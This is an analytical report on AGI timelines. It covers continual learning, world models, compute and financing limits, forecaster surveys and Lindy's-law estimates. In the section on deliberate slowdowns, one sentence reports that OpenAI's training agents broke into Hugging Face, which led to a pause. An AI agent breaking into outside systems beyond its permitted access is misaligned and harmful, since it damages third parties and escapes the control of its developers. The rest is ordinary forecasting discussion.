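These explanations have different implications for the shortfall premise. If evolution mainly gave people a useful starting point, pretraining can replace it, and developers need to do that pretraining only once. If evolution gave people a better learning method, more pretraining won't necessarily provide one.

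One test of today's methods is how easily a trained model picks up something new. Patel asked Amodei why developers were building practice environments to teach models particular software if the models could already learn efficiently from their prompts. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes the special training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent.

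Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and generalised much better. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, roughly as linear regression would. He expects training on a wide enough range of reinforcement learning tasks to improve generalisation in the same way.

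GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 supports Amodei, but a game is over much sooner than a job.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights after training. They can test one version thoroughly and then run it for millions of customers. If the weights changed with each conversation, every customer might need a separate copy, and someone would have to check those copies for newly learned errors or private information.

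There is also a technical problem. Training a network on something new can ruin what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights can demonstrate it:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly produce 2. In a new example, the inputs (1, 0) should produce 3. The second input is 0, so changing w₂ has no effect on the error, and gradient descent raises only w₁, to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but the old inputs produce 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, and gradient descent would find them if it trained on both examples together.

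Developers therefore usually mix old data with new when they retrain a model. This works, but they have to keep the old data and pay to process it again. The method suits occasional large updates better than teaching an assistant from a single correction.

### Substitutes for lasting memory

The simplest way to teach a trained model something is to put it in the prompt. Amodei says a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and that models do learn from such long contexts. He describes this as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job.

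A model would need a much longer context to hold six months of work. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 1,000 working hours would take in 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens, not counting anything else they saw. A transformer has to store intermediate results for every token it can refer back to. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or nearly 4 terabytes for 12 million tokens, compared with about 0.14 terabytes for the model's weights.

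Newer designs need less memory per token, and Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel objected that context lengths had stayed roughly the same for about two years, and that people found models performed worse on very long inputs. Amodei suggested that performance drops when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer customers.

The model can also summarise its experience and keep the notes, which take up little space but leave things out. Patel describes a coding assistant, Claude Code, undoing an improvement that he and the assistant had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Searching a store of complete records (retrieval) avoids this loss, but the software has to recognise which old record is relevant. An editor who has learned that a client hates slow openings, by contrast, doesn't need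 to look it up.

Developers can also collect experience from many users and periodically retrain the model. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Khurram Javed, a reinforcement learning researcher, counts this as continual learning in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But he considers it inefficient for anyone who wants to teach a model something specific, because their lesson competes with those of thousands of other users.

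### Changing the weights without losing old skills

Several recent experiments have made it easier to update a model without erasing what it has already learned. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory entries, with only a few active for any given word. They then trained it on new facts by changing only the entries that were active unusually often for those facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they updated all the weights. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a laboratory that works on memory and continual learning. On its website, Engram describes its models as "always training", according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

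Another approach is to keep training a model on the text it is reading, so that its weights store a compressed version of the text. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a small model using this method predicted long texts about as well as one with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. However, it was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text.

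In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a way to turn what a model learns from its prompt into lasting changes to its weights. They show the model a worked example, which improves its answers, then train it to give similar answers without the example. Their model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

These experiments are encouraging but much easier than real work. Remembering a set of facts, or a few skills that researchers have chosen, doesn't show that a model can work out which of a thousand remarks in an office are worth learning from.

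Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image classification tasks in sequence. In one experiment, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task, about the same as for a network with no intermediate layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks learning by occasionally giving little-used parts new random weights.

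Sutton now also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size and having the system learn which weights should change quickly and which should barely change. But the *Nature* experiments mainly measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones, so they don't establish his claim about forgetting.

### Patel's argument about employees

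Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job is based on his view that employees are valuable less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

Patel compares teaching a model through prompts to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries to play and has to leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel's own experience was less extreme. When he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions eventually improved, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

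This is why he expects models to take over many tasks but few whole jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that firms would get far more out of models if they reorganised work around what the models can do. Mowshowitz's argument is a good reason to expect many more narrow applications, but it doesn't show that a model could take over a whole job.

Amodei disagrees with Patel about whole jobs. He thinks wide training and long context may be enough for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't certain. Wide training gives a model more knowledge than any employee has, and long context lets it read everything relevant to a job when it starts. He says engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked there for a year, because it can read the code.

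Patel objected that programmers are unusual because their code already serves as an external memory. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but completed less work. Amodei said the gains within Anthropic were unambiguous, and that the company couldn't risk fooling itself. But Anthropic sells the product, and he didn't provide a measurement comparable to the study's.

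Patel and Amodei also disagree about video editing. Patel says his editors have spent months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei expects an AI to learn these preferences by watching earlier interviews, studying past edits, reading comments and asking the staff questions.

Much therefore depends on how much of a job's know-how is already recorded. A model could study every cut in an old video as an editing decision, but the reasons for a negotiator's choices may never be recorded. Where the record is poor, the system has to learn by trying things and asking questions, then keep what it learns. Under the earlier definition of general intelligence, it could keep these lessons in notes instead of its weights if the notes let it become competent quickly enough.

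A good test of learning from experience would be to give an agent the same job for six months and compare its performance in the last month with that in the first. Most benchmarks start afresh with every task, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent improves with practice.

Neither Patel nor Amodei expects the gap to last for decades. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does by 2032. In December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that labs would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and guessed at even odds that AI would match an experienced video editor within one to three years.

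### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks the problem begins with what models learn to predict. He wants an AI to have a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the AI's own actions. The AI could then compare possible actions before trying one, so it wouldn't need to learn everything by trial and error.

Predicting every pixel of a video is a wasteful way to build such a model. If someone throws a ball past a tree, the ball's path is fairly predictable, but the movement of each leaf is not. A language model has an easier task because it can give a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, while nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.

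LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the missing data instead. In simplified form, training reduces

error = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

where x is the visible part of a video and y is the hidden part. The network E turns each into a list of numbers that summarises it, and P predicts the second summary from the first. The summary can keep the position of the ball and discard the leaves.

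This formula has a useless solution in which E gives every video the same summary and the prediction is perfect. V-JEPA 2, a version Meta released in June 2025, avoids this by summarising the hidden part with a slowly updated copy of E that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly.

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train another network to predict how V-JEPA 2's summary of a scene would change when a robot arm moved. For each task, the system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the result of many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to that of the goal. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, and the system plans again.

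The robots picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, and the researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The results also depended on the camera's position.

V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of later training is not much more than a learner driver's 50, but it first trained on a million hours of video, which would take 114 years to watch. The result therefore supports the idea that extensive pretraining can reduce the experience needed for later learning, as Amodei also argues for language models. It doesn't show that LeCun has found a system that learns from as little total experience as a child does.

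LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models that take actions into account. Transformer describes the hope that these models could eventually simulate cause and effect outside the physical world and so help with goals such as entering a new market, which is far harder than moving a cup. Developers do not have to choose between his approach and the existing one, because other laboratories, including Google DeepMind, are building world models that generate video.

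### Sutton's case for learning from reward

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models start in the wrong place. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's weights don't change. He also argues that imitation doesn't define a right answer. An agent that learns from reward can test whether an action worked, and one that predicts events can compare its prediction with what happens.

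Patel replied that developers already use reinforcement learning to give language models goals, such as solving Olympiad mathematics problems. He said imitation could first teach a model enough to get some answers right, and the model could then learn from experience. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world responds. He accepted that starting with human knowledge needn't be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became too attached to that knowledge.

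Sutton's objection about goals applies better to pretraining than to today's deep-learning methods as a whole, which also include training by reward. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models' own experience in simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage of high-quality data. But deployed models still mostly lack the learning that Sutton describes as missing, because their weights normally stay fixed.

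He has a more general argument for why they shouldn't, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents as complex as any one AI, so no AI can model all of it accurately. It has to rely on approximations that suit its surroundings, and revise them when those surroundings change. Javed thinks simulations can't remove this need if people have to design them and correct their mistakes. He would prefer an agent to build its own simulation from experience.

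The argument makes continual learning look very useful, but it doesn't show where the learning has to happen. People can also revise a model's notes or replace the model every few months. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the relevant part of the world changes.

### What the new companies have shown

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed launched the company Oak Lab. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton said that deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the company hopes one day to create an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

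The two founders told Sequoia Capital that they wanted such an agent to have a trillion weights. Javed acknowledged that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thought it might become possible in five to ten years. He also expected results to get worse before they improved, and gave this as a reason why large laboratories, which have products to sell, would not try the approach. That may be true, but it also means that investors can't learn much from poor early results about whether the idea works.

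Ilya Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks making models 100 times larger would change them but not transform them, because their basic problem is that they generalise much worse than people. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research now matters more again.

Sutskever wants to build something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He says he has ideas about how to do this but can't discuss them freely. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company, SSI, had raised $3 billion and that little else was known about it. Sutskever said the company had made good progress over the previous year, but outsiders have no results to check.

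He does have a reasonable answer to the objection that SSI can't afford enough computing power. Large AI companies use much of theirs to serve customers, and new ideas don't always need huge experiments. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 graphics processors, he says. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer only after it had been shown to work at larger and larger scales.

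Belova and colleagues propose a collection of small specialist models as another way to avoid forgetting. An organisation could replace one model without retraining the others, so adding new medical knowledge couldn't damage the legal model. But someone still has to notice that a model is out of date and train its replacement, which leaves much of the learning to people.

### Refinements and departures

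Some of these shortfalls call for much bigger changes than others. The table uses the middle boundary from earlier (transformers, pretraining and reinforcement learning).

| Shortfall | Possible remedy | Refinement or departure |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs too many examples | Wider pretraining, or a better learning method | Refinement if pretraining can stand in for evolution; departure if Sutskever is right |
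| Lessons from a job don't last | Longer context, better notes, small updates to the weights | Refinement |
| New training overwrites old skills | Mixing in old data, or changing only a few weights | Refinement |
| Networks gradually lose the ability to learn | Giving little-used parts new random weights | Refinement, since gradient descent still does most of the work |
| Models predict words instead of consequences | World models that predict summaries | Departure, though still deep learning |
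| Models are poor judges of their own progress | A value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going | Refinement |

Sutskever supports the last verdict. He says a value function only speeds up what reinforcement learning could do without one, although he thinks a learner driver improves quickly partly because people have a reliable sense of how they are doing.

Oak Lab's plan is a departure because of how its remedies fit together. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than add the new algorithms to an existing one, because the system has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

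If an existing model became steadily better at one job through small updates to its weights, developers would have little reason to train a new one. But this kind of continual learning won't be enough if the model still needs thousands of examples for each lesson. Employers wouldn't keep a worker who had to make the same mistake a thousand times before learning from it, even if the worker never forgot anything.

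## If growth in computing slows: how long the gap could last

AI could stay narrow for decades even if today's methods would reach general intelligence at a large enough scale. That could happen only if the growth in computing that has driven AI so far slowed a great deal and better methods didn't make up for the slowdown.

### Where the growth has come from

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

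This growth came from better chips, from using more of them at once, and from running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by about 1.4x a year. It expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at about nine months, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could still finish first. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x.

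A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, gets almost the same figure from hardware alone. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones due at an OpenAI site in Texas in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or 3.55x a year.

Training runs have also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely. In its 2025 forecast for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that a single leading run occupied about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If training runs grew by 5x a year and total capacity by 2.5x, a leading run's share would double every year and reach 100 per cent after a little over five years.

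Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a similar calculation for whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five.

After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. To keep its computing power growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres annually, even as chips improved. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it every year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress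 to stop abruptly, though, because the industry could keep adding chips for years even on a constant budget.

### Money, construction and data

So far, AI companies have raised money more easily than their profits would suggest. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, promised to cover some of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but charged 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing.

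Financing could still become the limit later. A June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. Customers also compete with researchers for the same chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

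Construction times may slow growth in computing before a lack of money does. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. Investments of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see the returns from each stage before they pay for the next one. It estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

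This slowdown is hard to see in the data so far. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3x a year), according to Epoch AI.

Data probably allows several more years of growth, but the estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the usable supply by 2030, including images and video, at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations, or 120 to 400,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If training runs grow 5x a year, they would reach the low limit in three years and the high one in eight. Models can also generate some of their own training data.

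### Todd's argument about 2030

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that these limits make the years around 2030 unusually important. AI has improved quickly because companies keep multiplying both their computing power and their research staff. Todd expects them to run short of several things between about 2028 and 2032:

- Money: he expected a training run of around $10 billion by 2028. Another tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that would need trillions.
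- Power: AI chips might use 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40 per cent.
- Chips: TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, could fairly easily produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- People: OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and no company can keep that up for long.

Todd argues that by then, either AI will be good enough to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research, or progress will slow a lot. He gives the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though he says his estimate for AI with transformative effects by around 2030 varies between 30 and 80 per cent depending on the day. He also allows for outcomes in between, such as a gradual slowdown that pushes AGI into the early 2030s.

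This is a good argument that AGI becomes less likely in any given year after about 2032 if it hasn't arrived by then, but a weaker one for decades of narrow AI, because "much slower" could mean a delay of five years or thirty.

### How much of a slowdown would take decades

The following example is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, or whether any amount would be enough. Suppose it needs a million times more effective compute than today's best models. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The time needed is

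years = ln(1,000,000) / ln(c × m)

where c is the yearly growth factor for compute and m is the factor for methods.

| Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 5.1 |
| 5x | 1.3x | 7.4 |
| 1.4x | 3x | 9.6 |
| No growth | 3x | 12.6 |
| 1.4x | 1.3x | 23 |

If a developer spent the same amount on training every year, the computing it could buy would grow roughly 1.4x a year. Epoch's *Trends in AI* finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and the longer-run figure is nearer 30 per cent.

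A slowdown in computing would make the gap last for decades only if progress in methods slowed as well. Even if compute stopped growing altogether, methods that improved by 3x a year would close the gap in less than 13 years.

The table also assumes that the slowdown starts immediately. If compute instead keeps growing 5x a year and methods keep improving 3x a year until the end of 2030, then slow to 1.4x and 1.3x, effective compute would grow about 50,000-fold in the first four years and reach a millionfold around the end of 2035. The same slowdown would delay AGI until after 2046 only if AGI needed about a billion times more effective compute than today's models, rather than a million.

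Someone who expects decades of narrow AI for this reason therefore has to believe that AGI needs an enormous increase in effective compute, or that a severe slowdown is about to start. (For comparison, Todd puts the whole increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 300,000-fold.)

### Whether methods would slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect methods to slow down with computing. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some improvements pay off only at large scale. Their model has two parts:

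time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

C is training compute, E is the compute available for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the methods. λ measures how much discovery speeds up as experimental compute grows, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. F converts effective compute into METR's time horizon.

Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons grew exponentially. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the model can fit this history only if F is a power law, which means that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

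This makes the slowest row of the table more plausible than it looks. If growth in compute falls from 5x to 1.4x a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls by 79 per cent. In the model, the growth rate of methods then falls by the same proportion, from 3x to about 1.26x a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 24 years.

Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast is less extreme. It uses OpenAI's reported spending plans up to 2030, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. They expect AI to reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

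The forecast depends most on the assumption that compute limits research and extra researchers don't help. That assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving their own software on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes it and concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks won't prevent such a process. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent. But that calculation assumes staff numbers keep growing at the recent rate and doesn't include millions of AI systems doing research.

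The evidence for a power law is also thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the families, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The curve flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, so their main forecast may be too optimistic.

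A more recent problem is that time horizons have been growing faster than the model assumes, which is one doubling every seven months. METR's January 2026 table showed them doubling every 89 days since 2024, although a later correction lowered some of the newest values. OpenAI's total computing power grew quickly in 2024 and 2025, by about 4x a year, but that growth did not speed up by a comparable amount. Something besides the quantity of compute, probably reinforcement learning, must have contributed. Since the model would not have predicted this speed-up, it could also exaggerate the effect of a chip shortage.

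METR's own paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), takes a position in between. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown. That seems more likely to me than either extreme.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI progress can also slow because developers choose to slow it. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models until it had better safeguards. That month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the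 industry to slow down to gain an extra year or two for safety work.

A technical plateau means that developers can't get much better results, or can't get the chips and power to try. In a chosen pause, they could continue but decide not to. Benchmark scores would look the same in both cases, so a flat stretch in 2027 would not by itself be good evidence that deep learning has reached its limits. We would also need to know whether anyone was still training larger models.

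The pauses of 2026 were much too short to affect a forecast measured in decades. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test that included a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A two-year pause would delay AGI by about two years at most, and possibly less, because chip factories would keep running and developers could restart with far more computing power.

To keep AI narrow until 2046 in this way, governments would probably have to enforce a pause for a decade or more in every country able to train the largest models. They showed little sign of doing so in autumn 2026, when President Trump said the United States would not slow down. If they did, the prediction of decades of narrow AI would come true because of politics, and sceptics such as Marcus could still be wrong about the technology.

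### What surveys asked

People often cite surveys for the view that AGI is decades away, but most of the questions are about dates and don't mention today's methods.

The clearest exception is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its March 2025 report, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This supports the shortfall premise, but imprecisely, because one respondent might count a reasoning model as a scaled-up current approach while another counts it as something new. The survey was also done before AI systems did well on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. And a respondent who doubted that scaling would be enough could still expect AGI in 2032, if they thought researchers would soon find what was missing.

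The other forecasts in the table are about timing. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have good records on other questions. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who submits them.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | Shortfall |
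| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 | Timing only |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Timing only |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition | Timing only |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which has to pass several tests, including an old video game | August 2028 | Timing only |
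| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", which also has to assemble a model car | October 2032 | Timing only |
| AI Futures Project | AI that begins to improve itself | Within two to ten years | Timing only |

None of these surveys included a question on whether today's methods will both fall short and take decades to replace. Combining the AAAI's 76 per cent with a median of 2047 or 2050 would not be a reliable substitute, because different people gave those answers to different questions.

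In the FRI figures, the experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Someone who held exactly the median views would give a 40 per cent chance of AGI before 2050 (half of 80 per cent), which is not a confident prediction of decades without it. FRI also defines AGI more strictly than this report defines general intelligence, so the same experts would presumably give an earlier date under this report's definition.

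A system could pass Metaculus's tests without being able to learn most jobs, so even if the 2028 date is right, the system that passes them might not be generally intelligent.

### How earlier forecasts did

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI directly, because none of the surveys' target dates has passed and people disagree about whether AGI is already here. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But researchers can check some smaller predictions and see how the AGI forecasts have changed.

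In the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write passable essays by 2023, but driverless trucks are still rare. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task was about 2061. It was still 2060 in 2022, but moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Over the same year, the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

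Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method would give. I would discount it a little, because all the forecasters were watching the same few companies release the same AI models. The shift does show that a late median in a survey can change very quickly.

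Simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress on some measures. In 2025, Todd projected that AI would manage six-hour tasks by the end of 2026. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that length in February of that year. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasts that greatly overestimated progress have mostly been about vehicles and whole occupations, such as Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

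This record makes a median of 2050 weak evidence for decades of delay, but it doesn't follow that AGI is close. In its forecast for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that trends in compute can't be used to date general intelligence, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest and some abilities, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help, hadn't yet begun to improve with scale. About a year later, OpenAI released the AI-written mathematical manuscripts mentioned earlier. Models have done less well at ordinary work. When Epoch gave six leading models some of its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

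## How soon a replacement could be found

If today's methods lack something that general intelligence needs, AI will stay narrow until researchers find it. The delay premise is that this will take decades. The surveys in the last section don't help much in judging this, but the field's history offers a rough test, because researchers have replaced their main methods before.

### The argument from past discoveries

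In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to people who say AGI is too far off to worry about because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He thinks AGI may not be far off even if they are right about language models, because the wait depends on how new the paradigm has to be.

He lists the main advances that led to current chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, so in his view the missing advance might be about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as large as deep learning.

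Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a comparable advance in about nine more years. He expects an advance comparable to deep learning in sixteen years.

He doesn't write out a formula, but one follows if we assume that the present is a random moment in the life of the current era. Suppose the era has lasted T years so far, and that this is a fraction u of its total length. The total length is then T/u. The era ends within t more years if T/u is no more than T + t, which means that u is at least T/(T + t). If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then

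chance that the era ends within t years = t / (T + t)

For the transformer, this gives a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within 3 years and a 50 per cent chance within 9. The chance of no comparable advance in the next 20 years, by 2046, is 31 per cent for the transformer and 44 per cent for deep learning.

By this rule, someone who accepts the shortfall premise should think decades of delay somewhat less likely than not. That is enough to support Alexander's limited claim that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI as remote. But it doesn't make a long wait unlikely, since the same rule implies a 15 per cent chance of no transformer-sized advance in 50 years.

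### How much the rule depends on its assumptions

The table applies the rule to most of the landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Discovery that starts the clock | Years so far | Comparable advance within 3 years | None in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 9% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 17% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 31% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 44% |
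| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 75% |

The chance of a 20-year wait ranges from 9 to 75 per cent, depending on how big an advance AGI needs, so the shortfall and delay premises are connected. Evidence that today's methods are wrong at a basic level also makes a long delay more likely. If those methods need only one more addition, such as extended reasoning, there is little reason to expect a delay of decades.

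The list may also be misleading. The landmarks get closer together towards the present, which could mean that progress is speeding up or that people remember recent advances better. Someone who writes a similar list in 2060 might leave out the landmarks from 2022 and 2024.

The assumption about u is a choice too. It treats the age of the current era as the only relevant evidence, although we also know something about earlier ones. One way to use that knowledge is to suppose that advances arrive at random, at a steady rate whose size we don't know at all in advance. If there have been n comparable advances, and the earliest was S years ago, then

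chance of none in the next t years = [S / (S + t)]ⁿ

With one advance, this is the same as the earlier rule. If deep learning and the transformer both count as advances, the chance of no comparable advance in 20 years is (16/36)², or 20 per cent. Including the networks of 1967 raises the chance to (59/79)³, or 42 per cent. Each of these counts is defensible.

An advance as large as the transformer also might not provide the ability that current methods lack for AGI. The transformer made learning from text much more efficient, but it didn't let models keep learning after deployment. If only half of all advances that size helped with the missing ability, 20 years of research would count as 10, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years would rise from 31 to 47 per cent.

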